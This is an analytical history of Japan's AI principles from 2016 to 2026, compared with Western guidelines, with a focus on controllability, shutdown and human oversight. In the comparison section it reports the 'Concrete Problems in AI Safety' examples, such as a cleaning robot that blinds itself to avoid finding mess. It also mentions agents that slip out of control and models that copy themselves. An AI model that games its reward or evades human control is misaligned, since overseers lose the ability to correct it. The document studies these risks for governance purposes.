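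The February meeting was the only one planned for the new council before adoption. The members left several disputed phrases to be settled by email by about 7 March, and Sudoh and Kitano were to make the final decision. The public record therefore does not show whose wording was accepted in these last disputes. The ministers adopted the text on 29 March 2019.

The council continued after its original task was done and was still meeting under Sudoh in April 2023. When parliament later considered a law to promote AI, the upper house asked the government in a resolution to base AI research and use on the Social Principles. It also called for research on alignment, which it described as making AI act in line with human ethics, values and purposes.

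## What the 2019 Social Principles say

The ministers adopted a short text that sets out three values, then five changes in society, then seven principles. The council that wrote it addressed it to "society (especially state legislative and administrative bodies)", in the Cabinet Office's translation. MIC had written its 2017 guidelines for developers, but the council left developers to write their own principles.

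The tone is mostly hopeful. In the introduction, the council names environmental damage, economic inequality and the depletion of resources as problems that endanger "the survival of humankind", and it presents AI as a key technology for solving them.

### Three values

Under the value of dignity, the council wants people to use AI as a tool that makes them more creative and their work more rewarding. It warns that people could become too dependent on AI, and that others could use it to control their behaviour for the sake of efficiency and convenience. Under diversity and inclusion, it hopes that people with different backgrounds and beliefs can pursue their own idea of happiness. Sustainability means using AI to create businesses, reduce inequality and deal with problems such as climate change.

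The council had changed the warning about control while drafting the text. According to the Cabinet Office's minutes of the December 2018 meeting, Takao Nitta described the first draft as rejecting a society in which people depend on AI or AI rules over them (支配). Hiroshi Nakagawa said that people could not avoid depending on AI, so the text should warn only against depending on it too much. Hiroaki Kitano thought the opening of the passage was too negative.

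The council's consultation draft of January 2019 warned against a society that uses AI to control human behaviour. Nitta's earlier version had described AI itself holding power over people, whereas the draft was concerned with people using AI to gain power over others. That danger was much more immediate in 2019, and a law could address it. But the change removed the only hint in the passage on values that machines might escape human control.

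### The AI-Ready Society

The council's goal is an "AI-Ready Society", which has made the changes needed to benefit fully from AI and can introduce it immediately when necessary. Everyone would know enough to use AI at work and at home. Companies would base their strategies on AI, and all information would be in a form that AI could analyse.

The council lists five areas of change:

1. People should understand AI's strengths and weaknesses. They should know that data can be biased because of statistics, social conditions or someone's malice. Society also needs enough people who can design and build AI systems.
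2. Social systems such as health care, finance, transport and energy should adapt as AI develops, share data, and deal with any inequality or exclusion that AI causes.
3. Industry should offer flexible work, compete fairly, be open to other countries and invest in start-ups.
4. The innovation system should let universities, companies and the public take part in developing and evaluating AI, with safe access to data.
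5. Governance should bring these groups together with the state to identify problems, assess effects and decide on rules. It should also include people who have difficulty making themselves heard.

"Ready" here mainly means ready to benefit from AI. The introduction says that people should be able to use AI "effectively and safely", but the definition doesn't mention being prepared for AI to fail or able to manage without it.

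Keidanren used the term in a similar way in its own AI strategy, published on 19 February 2019. Kitano, who had led the work, presented the strategy to the council nine days later. According to the minutes, he described its five-level scale for companies. As he described it, the scale measures how well a company uses AI, not how safely. A company at the lowest level doesn't understand AI and leaves its systems entirely to contractors. A company at the highest level turns its operations into data in real time, and all its staff understand mathematics, data and AI.

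### The seven principles

Under the human-centric principle, the use of AI must not infringe the fundamental rights that the Constitution and international standards guarantee. People must decide for themselves how to use AI. Those who develop, supply and use it should share responsibility for the results, depending on the nature of the problem. Systems should be easy to use, so that people with little technical knowledge are not excluded.

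One member, Haruo Takeda of Hitachi, criticised the term "human-centric" at a UNESCO forum in Morocco in December 2018. He argued that humans had damaged their environment because they put themselves at the centre. He preferred "human-oriented" and wanted AI to serve all human beings, especially future generations.

The council wrote most about education and literacy. It expects policymakers and managers to understand AI accurately and to have the knowledge and ethics to use it properly. Users need a general understanding of AI, while developers should know the technology and also study business models, social science and ethics. The council wants people to have opportunities to learn from early childhood to old age, and everyone to have access to the basics of AI, mathematics and data science. Lessons should cover the limits of AI, and companies and citizens should help so that schools don't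 have to do everything.

The privacy principle is based on the fact that AI can infer a person's politics, finances and tastes from data about their behavior. Under the principle, services that use personal data, including government services, should not violate anyone's freedom, dignity or equality. They should keep the data accurate and give people a meaningful role in managing it. Medical histories and criminal records need more protection than semi-public information.

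On security, the council says that AI makes many systems safer but cannot always deal with rare events or deliberate attacks. It wants society to weigh the benefits against the risks, protect itself against cyberattacks, and fund research on AI risk, both to find immediate remedies and to understand the risks deeply. It also says society must not depend on only one or a few types of AI. When commenters asked why, Cabinet Office staff proposed replying that a variety of systems would help society withstand attacks and accidents.

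The fair competition principle is about the concentration of power. A country that dominates AI must not use its position to collect data unfairly or infringe other countries' sovereignty. A dominant company must not use unfair means to collect data or compete. AI should also not give a few groups an unfair share of wealth and influence. Cabinet Office staff noticed that the European Union's draft guidelines had no such principle and suggested presenting it as an original Japanese contribution.

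Fairness, accountability and transparency form a single principle. The council rejects unjustified discrimination based on race, sex, nationality, age, politics or religion. It wants people to receive an explanation suited to the case, which may include that AI is in use, where its data came from, and the steps taken to ensure appropriate results. It also calls for opportunities for open discussion where necessary, and a mechanism to ensure that people can trust the AI, its data and its algorithms.

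The innovation principle calls for cooperation across borders, easier movement of staff between universities and companies, and shared data and computing power. It also calls for research on ethics and economics, and for "AI engineering", which covers methods of developing, testing and operating AI. It directs the government to reform regulations that hinder the use of AI.

### What developers have to do

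The council devotes only two paragraphs to developers and companies. It says they should "establish and comply with" their own principles, based on the values and the seven principles. It hopes for a non-binding international consensus on what their principles should contain.

The December draft included six examples of principles for developers. Kitano argued that the social principles already covered nearly all the same ideas, so it might be better to have developers work out the details within that framework. The final text omits the examples. It also doesn't mention MIC's 2017 guidelines, although the council had started from them and they would have filled the gap.

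This arrangement lets a hospital supplier and a games company write rules that suit their own products, but it also lets each company judge whether it has kept its own rules. JEITA had asked the council to consider defining levels of compliance for both developers and users, and IBM's Japanese arm had asked how people would identify companies whose AI was safe to use. Staff referred IBM's question to the national AI strategy, and the final text sets no levels of compliance.

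### Control and autonomy

None of the seven principles deals with controllability, although MIC's experts had included it in both 2016 and 2017. The council instead says that even if machines can handle complex work, humans still need to answer the question "What are we using AI for?" It also says that people must judge and decide for themselves how to use AI.

Both statements are mainly about decisions people make before a system starts. Controllability also covers what they can do while it is running, such as supervising, stopping or disconnecting it. When the council debated a clause on human intervention in February 2019, Shinichi Urakawa said the points already listed under the human-centric principle made the clause unnecessary. Those points don't really replace it, because choosing a system well doesn't ensure that people can interrupt it.

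Suppose a hospital uses AI to assign beds. Its managers have chosen the purpose, trained the staff and told the patients, so they have followed the council's advice. Then an earthquake brings in hundreds of injured people, and the system, which has never handled such an emergency, keeps beds free for routine operations. The council admits that AI may fail in this kind of rare event, but it doesn't ask the supplier to make the system easy to override or the hospital to have a plan for working without it. A careful hospital might do both as part of general risk management.

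The council's remedies for over-dependence also focus mostly on people. It recommends literacy education and the promotion of proper use, which could help staff notice when the system is wrong, but they would still need a way to act on what they noticed. In its April 2019 slides, *「人間中心のＡＩ社会原則」及び「ＡＩ戦略2019(有識者提案)」について* (内閣府, 2019), the Cabinet Office summed up all seven principles as using AI for people's happiness without depending on it too much, which makes over-dependence the only danger in the summary.

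The text is also in some tension with the reasons for leaving out the clause on intervention. Nakagawa had criticised Europeans for seeing AI as a tool that people could fully control, yet the council's text repeatedly calls AI a tool (道具) and says that people should master it. If AI is a tool, it is natural to ask for a way to switch it off. If it is more like an environment that people live and work in, as Nakagawa thought, people need some other form of control, and the council doesn't propose one.

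The main text of the Social Principles mentions machine autonomy only once, in a European definition of AI as a system that may have some autonomy. The council doesn't use the phrase "individual autonomy", which appears in MIC's guidelines, but it expresses the idea when it warns against using AI to manipulate people's decisions and wants people to decide for themselves.

The member of the public who worried about identical AIs all reacting the same way also proposed a principle against positive feedback loops, in which connected systems keep reinforcing each other's behaviour until something fails. Staff suggested adding "security by design" (building in protection from the start). Nakagawa found the term too narrow and said the concern was closer to "safety by design". The final text contains neither term and doesn't mention feedback loops.

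### The Japanese original

The official translation is mostly accurate, but a comparison with the Japanese text of 29 March 2019 shows several differences in emphasis:

| Subject | Official English | Close translation of the Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| Setting objectives | "necessary for humans to set objectives" | The same |
| Deciding how to use AI | People "must judge and decide for themselves" | The council calls on people to judge and decide for themselves (求められる) |
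| Rare events and attacks | AI may fail with "currently available technologies" | AI may fail with any technology that people can now foresee (想定できる) |
| Explanations | "should be given" | People must be able to obtain them (得られなければならない) |
| AI and the public good | Use AI "for the public good of humanity" | Use AI as a public good belonging to humanity (公共財として) |

The line on rare events matters most for safety. The English version reads as a comment on the products of 2019 that better products might soon make outdated, but in Japanese the council extends the warning to imaginable technology that did not yet exist.

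The stronger wording on explanations was deliberate. BSA had called the clause "overly prescriptive", and staff told the council in February that they had kept "must" despite such comments. A foreign company that reads only the translation would therefore think Japan expects less of it than it does.

The largest difference is a footnote that exists only in Japanese. In it, the council lists five "critical concerns" on which the European Union's expert group had not reached agreement:

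- identifying people without their consent
- AI systems that hide what they are
- scoring citizens without their consent
- lethal autonomous weapons
- potential longer-term concerns

The council adds that Japan should also study these matters in future, as necessary. The footnote was not in the January draft, so the council added it after the public consultation began.

This footnote is the text's only reference to long-term AI risk. It shows that the principles are incomplete, but it sets no date for completing them and gives nobody the task. It is also all that the final text has on AI weapons, which Kazuto Ataka had wanted to ban in principle.

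### Are the principles too general to break?

In December 2018 the Japan Medical Association's representative asked whether the text would be more like a constitution, a law or a guideline, and whether anyone could be punished for violating it. Osamu Sudoh answered that it was basically a philosophy, and in that respect like a constitution, but that it had no binding force. He hoped others would write guidelines that reflected it.

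It is often impossible to tell whether someone has broken one of these principles, which is a bigger problem than the lack of penalties. A bank that turns down a loan application should give the customer an "appropriate" explanation, but the bank decides what is appropriate. Other duties belong to "society", so no one in particular has to fulfil them. For example, if every hospital in Japan buys the best diagnostic system on the market, the country may end up depending on a single AI even though no hospital has done anything wrong.

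This criticism applies to some clauses more than others. A patient can find out whether a hospital mentioned that it was using AI. BSA would probably not have objected to the clause on explanations if it had thought that companies could ignore it.

The best defence of the general wording is that the council was writing mainly for lawmakers and officials, who need to know what to aim for and can add definitions, deadlines and penalties when they deal with a particular field. A text that set these for medicine, banking and transport at once would have been very long and soon out of date. The council also expected revisions, although staff refused a request to set a date.

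The defence works only if lawmakers follow up, and for several years the government preferred not to legislate. In 2021, METI consulted the public on a guide to putting AI principles into practice. One commenter asked what a company would gain by following a guideline with no legal force, or lose by ignoring it, and feared that nobody would consult it. METI replied in *「AI 原則実践のためのガバナンス・ガイドライン ver. 1.0」の意見募集に寄せられた御意見について* (経済産業省, 2022) that it considered binding rules for all fields inappropriate for the time being, because AI was still developing and its risks varied with its use. It still thought companies should manage those risks to a level that the people affected could accept.

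The Social Principles did shape other policy documents, mostly more soft law. In March 2019 the science minister, Takuya Hirai, presented slides that set out the principles together with a draft national AI strategy. The draft was headed by the same three values and used the principles as its section on ethics. Global NAPs' *Japan* reports that the country's national action plan on business and human rights lists the principles among the measures already in place for new technologies. In METI's slides of August 2024, an official traced the government's later guidelines for AI businesses back to the principles.

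### The AI Promotion Act and after

Japan's first general law on AI, the AI Promotion Act, gives a better test of whether the principles guided legislation. In its outline of the bill from December 2024, the government listed four basic principles of its own:

- Japan should keep the ability to develop AI and make its AI industry more competitive.
- It should promote AI as a whole, from basic research to use in the economy and society.
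- AI research and use should be transparent and appropriate.
- Japan should cooperate with other countries and take a leading role.

The council had called for all four principles in some form in 2019. Three of them are about promotion or international standing, and only the third is a safeguard. The outline's list doesn't mention human dignity, over-dependence or people's right to decide how to use AI, but it does refer to the principles of two earlier laws, on digital society and on science and technology, which the new principles were to supplement. The government seems to have taken more from the council's principle on innovation than from its warnings.

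The Act came partly into force on 4 June 2025 and fully on 1 September. On 19 December, the government's AI headquarters adopted a guideline under Article 13 to encourage everyone involved with AI to develop and use it properly. Like the Social Principles, the guideline relies on voluntary effort. The dates come from *AI セーフティ ファクトシート 2025*, issued on 31 March 2026 by the Japan AI Safety Institute (AISI), which publishes advice on testing AI systems.

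AISI puts the Social Principles first in its list of Japan's main AI policies, ahead of the national innovation strategies, the law and the newer guidelines. It also repeats their very broad definition of AI. Seven years after their adoption, the principles therefore still had a place in official policy, even though more recent texts contained more detailed advice for companies.

In 2019 the council wanted the state to listen to many groups, including people who struggle to be heard, but it did not specify how long consultations should last. In June 2026 the government allowed less than a week for comments on a draft of its basic plan for AI. The Japan Association of New Economy protested that industry could not respond properly in that time and asked for about a month, as long as the Cabinet Office had given the public to comment on the Social Principles. The association had already complained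 about a similar process for the December guideline.

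## The 2019 Utilization Guidelines for users and service providers

The Social Principles asked companies to write their own rules for AI but gave them little help. The Conference toward AI Network Society published more detailed advice, the *AI Utilization Guidelines*, on 9 August 2019. The Conference had written its 2017 draft for developers, but the new guidelines were for people who use AI, including companies that sell AI-based services.

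A second set of guidelines was necessary because a learning system keeps changing after its developer sells it. A hospital may train the system on patient data the developer never saw, connect it to other machines or use it for a task it wasn't designed for. The developer cannot be responsible for all of these changes and uses. The Conference concluded that users also had matters to consider, and that listing them would help settle what developers, users and data suppliers could expect of one another.

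Draft principles for users came out in July 2018. In March 2019, officials at the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC) proposed how to develop the draft and what to say on each point, and by May they had prepared detailed slides to accompany it. At least one duty was added after the May draft. In the final Japanese slides, MIC expects service providers to offer AI services on fair terms. The English translation omits this duty.

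Users do not have to consider all ten principles. They choose the ones relevant to their purpose and situation, then decide voluntarily what to do about them. This saves a small business, such as a florist using a chatbot, much unnecessary work, but it also lets a company skip the principle it would find hardest to follow.

### The classes of user

The Conference kept its 2017 definition of AI, including the footnote that leaves room for AGI, and sorted the people around an AI system by what they do with it:

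- AI service providers offer AI services to others as a business.
- Business users use AI in their own work. They include public bodies and non-profit professionals.
- Consumer users use AI outside business.
- Data providers supply data for AI systems that others use.
- Third parties are people whose rights or interests are at stake when others use AI. The Conference asks nothing of them.

One company can belong to several classes. If it develops an AI service, sells it and also uses it in its own offices, the Conference recommends that it read both sets of guidelines.

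The Conference's expectations also depend on who operates the system. A business user who doesn't operate the AI cannot monitor it as closely as one who does, but should promptly ask the developer or provider to act when something is wrong. The Conference "expects" businesses to take measures that it only "recommends" to consumers, except that a consumer who operates an AI system may have to take as much care as a company.

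### The ten principles

| Principle | Service providers and business users | Consumers |
|---|---|---|
| Proper utilization | Use AI within its proper scope, let people intervene where necessary and possible, and prepare for accidents | Learn what the system can do, install updates and report problems |
| Data quality | Check the training data, set a minimum accuracy and retrain the AI if it falls short | Follow the provider's advice when collecting data for the AI |
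| Collaboration | Follow common standards, and analyse the risks of linking systems | Remember that links between systems can cause or amplify problems |
| Safety | Prevent harm through actuators or other devices, and plan a response to it | Check and update AI that could hurt someone |
| Security | Take reasonable precautions by the standards of the day | Follow security advice and report concerns |
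| Privacy | Keep the AI from passing on personal data without consent | Avoid telling secrets to a pet robot out of affection |
| Human dignity and individual autonomy | Guard against manipulation and over-dependence | Recognise that AI may manipulate their decisions or feelings |
| Fairness | Look for bias in data and algorithms, and let people judge the results | Ask about decisions that seem doubtful |
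| Transparency | Keep logs, and explain results that strongly affect people's rights | No advice |
| Accountability | Publish a policy on the use of AI, and notify people it may seriously affect | Do what their knowledge allows |

The 2019 Utilization Guidelines add principles on proper utilization and data quality that were not in the 2017 draft R&D guidelines. Fairness and dignity, which the 2017 draft covered under ethics, are separate principles in the 2019 document. Controllability and user assistance no longer have their own principles.

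Under the principle of proper utilization, providers should tell customers what an AI system is for, what risks it carries, and how often to check it, especially if it updates itself. They should also warn customers when an update could disrupt other systems. For example, a software update might cause a household appliance to conflict with the robot that manages the house. If a system could injure people, providers should check beforehand that the customer is reliable, and may need to keep logs to detect misuse.

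Data quality is the most technical principle. The Conference toward AI Network Society's *Detailed Explanation on Key Points Concerning AI Utilization Principles* (2019), the slides attached to the guidelines, recommends checking where data came from, leaving out pictures that even a person cannot identify, and including examples that machines easily get wrong. It also advises providers and business users to decide in advance how accurate the AI must be, considering how often and how badly its errors could infringe people's rights, what is technically possible, and the cost. "Accuracy" here also covers whether a system produces hate speech. The Conference warned that attackers could mislead a system with changes to its input too small for people to notice, or spoil its training with wrong labels.

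### Safety outside the AI

As in 2017, the safety principle covers only harm through actuators or other devices. Its most useful advice is to avoid relying on the AI alone for safety. The Conference illustrated this with an example from Yoshinobu Sato, an adviser to the machinery maker Nabtesco, of a care robot that could bump into or drop a patient. The AI handles only the robot's basic movements. Separate parts of the control unit, connected to touch and speed sensors, control the robot's speed and stop it in an emergency. Engineers can test these parts even if nobody can fully predict what the AI will do.

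Companies should also prepare a response to accidents. They should restore an earlier version of the system or switch to a substitute, and establish and report what harm the system did. If possible, they should also shut it down with a "kill switch" and disconnect it from the network. The Conference suggested insurance to compensate victims, and an investigation by an independent body after severe damage.

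### Dignity and autonomy

The Conference's advice on dignity started from the view that humans and AI have different natures. It said people should not treat AI like a human being, because AI supports human activity. It asked companies to guard against AI that manipulates consumers' decisions or emotions, for instance by warning consumers when they use a service. It accepted "nudging", in which AI steers people towards a rational choice, but referred companies that use it to the 2017 advice on giving users real opportunities to choose.

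The 2019 Utilization Guidelines advise consumers to recognise that AI may be manipulating them. This advice is hard to follow because manipulation works best on people who don't notice it. Companies are better placed to prevent it, but the Conference did not say how to distinguish manipulation from helpful nudging.

The 2019 Utilization Guidelines were more specific about profiling, the use of data to infer what a person is like or will do. A profile may be false, undervalue someone by looking at only a few traits, or penalise a person for resembling an unpopular group. It may also identify someone in anonymous data. The Guidelines advised companies to consider these disadvantages before using profiles in important decisions.

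### When a person should decide

The Conference offered five criteria for judging whether a person needs to take part in a decision:

- which of the end users' rights, interests and wishes the decision affects
- how reliable the AI is compared with people
- how much time a person would have to decide
- how capable that person is likely to be
- how much protection the subject of the decision needs, for example whether the AI is answering one person's application or a mass of applications from another AI

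Less than six months earlier, the council for the Social Principles had rejected a sentence on human intervention, partly because AI sometimes performs better than people. The Conference made that one of five criteria, which was a better solution. A system that prevents aircraft collisions has to act within seconds and may be more reliable than a pilot, so it can act alone. A loan application affects someone's life and can wait for a bank employee to review it. The Conference did not rank the criteria, so they help less when they conflict, as they would if a diagnostic program were more accurate than the doctor but a mistake could kill the patient.

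Fairness can also be a reason to involve a person in a decision when the future is hard to predict statistically, the decision needs a justification, or the training data is probably biased against a minority. For example, an employee should be able to learn the reasons for an evaluation.

The Conference also recognized that a person who makes the final decision may simply agree with the AI every time. It recommended deciding beforehand what the person should check and giving them an explanation of the AI's result. The company can also compare the result with another AI's, or change the input slightly to see whether the answer changes. If a machine hands control back to a person, the people concerned should know in advance who is responsible before, during and after the handover. The provider should explain when the handover will happen and train the user, as MIC's 2016 panel had proposed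 for drivers of self-driving cars.

### A bank buys a credit-screening service

The guidelines end with a table of when to consider each point. Suppose that a bank buys a service for screening loan applications, trains it on its own records and operates it:

1. Planning: The bank decides what the AI is for and roughly what data it needs. The table has no column for this phase, although it is the easiest time to decide against using AI.
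2. Building: The bank checks its records, trains and tests the system, and sets a minimum accuracy. It also considers fairness, how to explain refusals, and which decisions its staff will make.
3. Implementation: The bank connects the AI to its other systems. Security, logs and the risks of linked systems now need attention, and the AI must not pass on customers' data without their consent.
4. Deployment: The bank tells applicants that it uses AI, and agrees with the provider on how they will handle accidents.
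5. Operation: Staff monitor the AI, because it may change as it learns. If its behaviour changes, the bank should inform the public again.

In the building phase, the bank's hardest choice is which definition of fairness to use. Suppose that 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and that 600 of the men but only 400 of the women earn enough to qualify. An AI system that uses applicants' incomes but not their sex will approve 60 per cent of the men and 40 per cent of the women. This meets one definition in the Conference's slides, which requires leaving sex out of the data, but fails another, which requires the same approval rate for both groups. A third definition requires equal error rates for both. The Conference warned that enforcing such a rule can make the AI less accurate, and left the choice to the bank.

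The table is incomplete as a checklist because it lists the quality of training data and the ability to explain results only under the building phase. Elsewhere in the guidelines, the Conference expects the bank to retrain an AI system whose accuracy declines, and this retraining would happen during operation.

If the provider runs the system and the bank only sends it applications, there are just two phases, before use and during use. The bank then depends on the provider for information and repairs, but can still decide whether to accept each result.

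### What became of controllability

In 2017 the Conference advised developers to assess beforehand whether they could control a system, and to consider whether supervision, shutdown, disconnection and repair would work. The Conference still named loss of control as a risk of AI in its 2019 guidelines, and divided the countermeasures among several principles. The principle of proper utilization covers human intervention, the principle of safety and security covers the kill switch, and the principle of collaboration covers loss of control through connected systems.

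Human involvement therefore preserves only part of controllability. A person who reviews an AI's decisions can reject a bad one, but this doesn't ensure that anyone can stop a system that acts without waiting for approval. The Conference asked operators to monitor their systems and plan for accidents, but it didn't repeat the earlier advice to check beforehand whether control would work.

A user without access to the model can still ignore its output, switch to another system, cut the connection, put independent safety devices around it, keep logs and demand a repair. They usually cannot correct a badly chosen goal. Restoring an earlier version is possible only if someone has kept it. A customer of a cloud service can stop using the AI but cannot switch it off for everyone else. Buyers have the most influence before signing the contract, but none of the ten principles advises them to refuse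 a system they could not stop.

### Did companies use the guidelines?

There is little direct evidence that users and service providers followed the guidelines. The Conference hoped that voluntary care would win customers' trust and so increase demand for AI. It noted in 2019 that more companies were publishing AI principles and that some asked internal ethics committees for approval.

Some companies acted before MIC did. Fujitsu adopted five principles on 13 March 2019, including respect and support for people's own decisions. MIC officials told the Conference that month that Fujitsu had also set up a committee of outside experts whose assessments go to the board.

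The electronics company OKI adopted its AI principles on 30 September, seven weeks after the guidelines appeared. *OKI グループ AI 原則* (竹内 and 伊加田, 2019) mentions guidelines and principles from Japan, other countries and various companies as background. Because OKI had so many examples to draw on, the timing is weak evidence of MIC's influence.

A later scheme left a clearer record. The G7 countries ask developers of advanced AI to report publicly on how they follow a 2023 code of conduct, which came out of talks that Japan started as host of the G7. By March 2026, 25 organisations had reported, including nine Japanese companies. Some companies are therefore willing to report on their conduct voluntarily, but these figures don't measure whether their systems became safer.

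### The AI Guidelines for Business

By 2023 Japanese companies could consult MIC's guidelines for developers, MIC's guidelines for users, and METI's guide to putting AI principles into practice. In May of that year the government's AI Strategy Council said that Japan needed "guardrails" for AI as well as promotion, according to METI's slides of August 2024. In April 2024 the two ministries merged the three texts into the AI Guidelines for Business, which replaced them.

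The merged text is still soft law, and the ministries plan to keep updating it. They issued version 1.1 in March 2025 and version 1.2 on 31 March 2026. Version 1.2, the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications and Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry's *AI Guidelines for Business* (2026), is addressed to developers, providers and business users. Consumers and data providers are no longer included, but companies should still protect people outside the business whom their AI affects.

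There are again ten principles. Seven apply to each company: human-centric AI, safety, fairness, privacy, security, transparency and accountability. Companies are to work with society on the other three: education, fair competition and innovation. Proper use and the quality of training data now come under safety, while dignity and autonomy come under the human-centric principle.

Controllability has returned and also falls under safety. Companies should "ensure controllability that allows humans to control AI as necessary", with regular and objective monitoring. How much control is necessary depends on the AI's purpose and on how likely and how serious a violation of rights would be. This guidance is stronger than the 2017 request to "pay attention to" controllability, and it applies to providers and business users as well as developers.

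### AI agents and human oversight

In version 1.2, the ministries added a definition of an AI agent, a system that perceives its environment and acts autonomously to achieve a specific goal. They also defined "physical AI", which acts in the real world through machines. 総務省's *AI事業者ガイドライン（第1.2版）別添（付属資料）* (2026), the appendix, gives examples of how the human user's role can differ. In one, a program highlights possible cancer during an endoscopy, and a doctor looks at the image and makes the diagnosis. In another, an airline's agent suggests a destination, finds a seat and books the flight.

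According to the appendix, an agent may order goods or delete files when nobody intended it to. Agents that connect to other AI over the internet may also become impossible to control. MIC's experts had associated this danger with AI networking since 2016, and it now applies to products on sale.

The ministries still rely heavily on human judgement. They warn of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much, and suggest that people think of their own reasons before approving an AI's assessment. In a March 2026 draft of the main text, the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications also wants companies to tell people when AI is used to help evaluate them, to have a human make a reasonable judgement, and to explain it on request. These steps suit the doctor and the bank but are harder to apply to an agent that takes hundreds of small actions between human checks.

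For developers of the most advanced systems, the draft reproduces the G7 code of conduct, which includes testing for dangers such as models that copy themselves or train other models. These developers "should comply" with the code under the previous wording, but under the draft it is only "desirable" that they refer to it.

In a footnote to the appendix, the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications acknowledges that human monitoring alone may well be too slow for fast interactions between AI systems. It hopes for work on new methods, such as having AI systems monitor one another, an idea the Conference had proposed in 2017.

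## Control, autonomy and long-term risk compared with Western principles

Western governments and private groups were also writing AI principles in these years. Five of their texts are close enough to Japan's in date and subject for a comparison:

- The White House report of October 2016 is the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). The council coordinates science policy across the American federal government. It wrote the report after five public workshops, including one on safety and control.
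- The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) are 23 short statements that grew out of the institute's conference in California. Early signers included Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, according to GeekWire.
- *Ethically Aligned Design* comes from the IEEE, an international association of engineers, which published drafts in December 2016 and December 2017 and a first full edition on 25 March 2019.
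- The European Union's ethics guidelines are the work of AI HLEG, an expert group that the European Commission appointed. It presented a draft on 18 December 2018 and the final text on 8 April 2019.
- The OECD adopted its Recommendation on AI on 22 May 2019.

None of the five is binding law.

### MIC's comparison table

MIC's own *Comparison of AI guidelines* is dated 9 August 2019, the day the Conference published the Utilization Guidelines. It sets eight documents side by side: three from Japan, all the Western texts above except the White House report, and the tenets of the Partnership on AI, a group of technology companies and other organisations. Officials chose sixteen values, such as privacy and fairness, and copied matching passages from each document.

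Six of the eight documents have an entry in the row headed "Human intervention and controllability", all except those from the IEEE and the Partnership on AI. However, the entries are about different powers. The Asilomar Principles and Japan's Social Principles are about deciding how to use AI in the first place, while the Utilization Guidelines are about accepting or rejecting an AI's judgement. Only the entry from Japan's 2017 draft is about stopping a system that is already running. The European and OECD entries mention "human oversight" and "capacity for human determination", which could mean any of these.

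The table also understates MIC's own work. The Conference had recommended a "kill switch" to companies in the slides attached to the Utilization Guidelines, but officials left it out of the rows on control and safety.

The officials' comparison table has no row for long-term risk. They put the Asilomar principle on superintelligence under "Sustainable society", next to passages about climate change and inequality, and the one on self-improving AI under safety, where its text is cut off mid-sentence. The table omits the Asilomar principle on catastrophic risks and the footnote on AGI from the Conference's own guidelines.

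In the row on collaboration between AI systems, both sets of MIC guidelines warn that connecting systems can cause or amplify problems, whereas the OECD passage concerns technical standards and the Partnership's concerns consultation with businesses. The European experts came closest to MIC's concern under the heading of safety, where they mentioned other artificial agents that might interact with a system "in an adversarial manner". They had attackers in mind, while MIC also worried about accidents.

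Academic reviews have the same difficulty with broad categories. In 2019 Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena reviewed 84 sets of AI guidelines from around the world and found freedom or autonomy in 34 of them. A year later Jessica Fjeld and her colleagues at Harvard found human control in 69 per cent of 36 documents. Their count included a right to have a person review a decision and a right to opt out, as well as general statements about control, so it doesn't show how many groups wanted people to be able to stop a machine.

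### The texts side by side

Five narrower questions separate the documents better. For *Ethically Aligned Design*, the answers cover only its eight general principles.

| Text | Separate principle of human control? | Shutdown named? | Machine autonomy | AGI or superintelligence? | Addressee and force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House report, 2016 | No, but a section on safety and control | Not in that section | Defined as working with little or no human control | Yes, at length | Federal agencies, industry and schools; recommendations |
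| Asilomar Principles, 2017 | Yes | No | Highly autonomous systems should keep to human values | Yes | Mainly AI researchers and developers; voluntary |
| Draft R&D Guidelines, 2017 | Yes | Yes | "Autonomous AI" in a footnote | AGI, in a footnote | Developers; soft law |
| *Ethically Aligned Design*, 2019 | No | No | The subject of the whole text | No | Creators and operators; voluntary |
| Social Principles, 2019 | No | No | Only in a European definition | No, but a footnote in Japanese on "longer-term concerns" | Society, especially the state; soft law |
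| EU guidelines, 2018–2019 | Yes | Yes, as a stop button in the detailed advice | Mainly a concern about weapons | AGI, in the draft's main text and a footnote to the final version | Mainly developers and companies that use AI; voluntary |
| OECD Recommendation, 2019 | No, part of a principle on human values | No | No separate principle | No | "AI actors" and governments; recommendation |
| Utilization Guidelines, 2019 | No, spread over several principles | Yes | Criteria for when a person should decide | AGI, in a footnote | Service providers and users; soft law |

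### Ways of keeping control

The White House set the strictest condition for releasing an AI system. The National Science and Technology Council wrote that if developers lack justified confidence that a system is safe and controllable, "the system cannot and should not be deployed". The Conference's 2017 advice contains no such condition. In its conclusion, quoted in EPIC's *White House Releases Reports on Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), the council also used the strong verb that Japan later gave up, saying practitioners "must ensure that AI-enabled systems are governable".

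But the White House did not provide a way to enforce this condition, which appears in an account of what experts said at the workshops. The recommendations that follow are milder. One is that AI and safety professionals should work towards "a mature field of AI safety engineering". The council observed that engineering usually begins as a craft that relies on intuition and later acquires established theory and rigorous methods. It thought AI developers could learn from the builders of aircraft, bridges and power plants how to test a system, manage its risks and argue that it is safe.

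The White House also explained more fully how control can fail. Like the Conference nine months later, it drew on *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. The Conference took only reward hacking from the paper, but the White House reproduced all five of the problems that its authors had illustrated with a cleaning robot:

- Side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because that lets it clean faster.
- Reward hacking: it switches off its vision so that it finds no mess.
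- Oversight: it must learn to throw away sweet wrappers but keep lost phones, although people cannot check every choice.
- Exploration: it tries putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet.
- A new environment: habits that it learned on a factory floor are dangerous in an office.

The Japanese draft was more specific about countermeasures than the White House report, though the report explained more about the problem. The White House experts wanted systems that could pass safely from the "closed world" of the laboratory to the "open world" outside, and MIC's secretariat used the same contrast two months later. But the Conference also listed shutdown, disconnection and repair, which the White House report did not discuss in its section on control.

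The Asilomar Principles are less practical than either. Under their principle of human control, people "should choose how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems" to achieve objectives that people have chosen. Japan's Social Principles similarly call for people to set the objectives and decide how to use AI, but the clause on using AI has no equivalent of "whether". This small difference in wording fits Japan's official view that the country needed AI. Neither text mentions switching a system off.

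The European experts put "human agency and oversight" first among their seven requirements. They described three forms of oversight, according to TALP (2019), a Barcelona research centre that reproduced the announcement. A human in the loop can intervene in every decision, a human on the loop monitors the system and intervenes if necessary, and a human in command oversees the system's activity as a whole and decides when to use it. The experts also required a fall-back plan in case something goes wrong.

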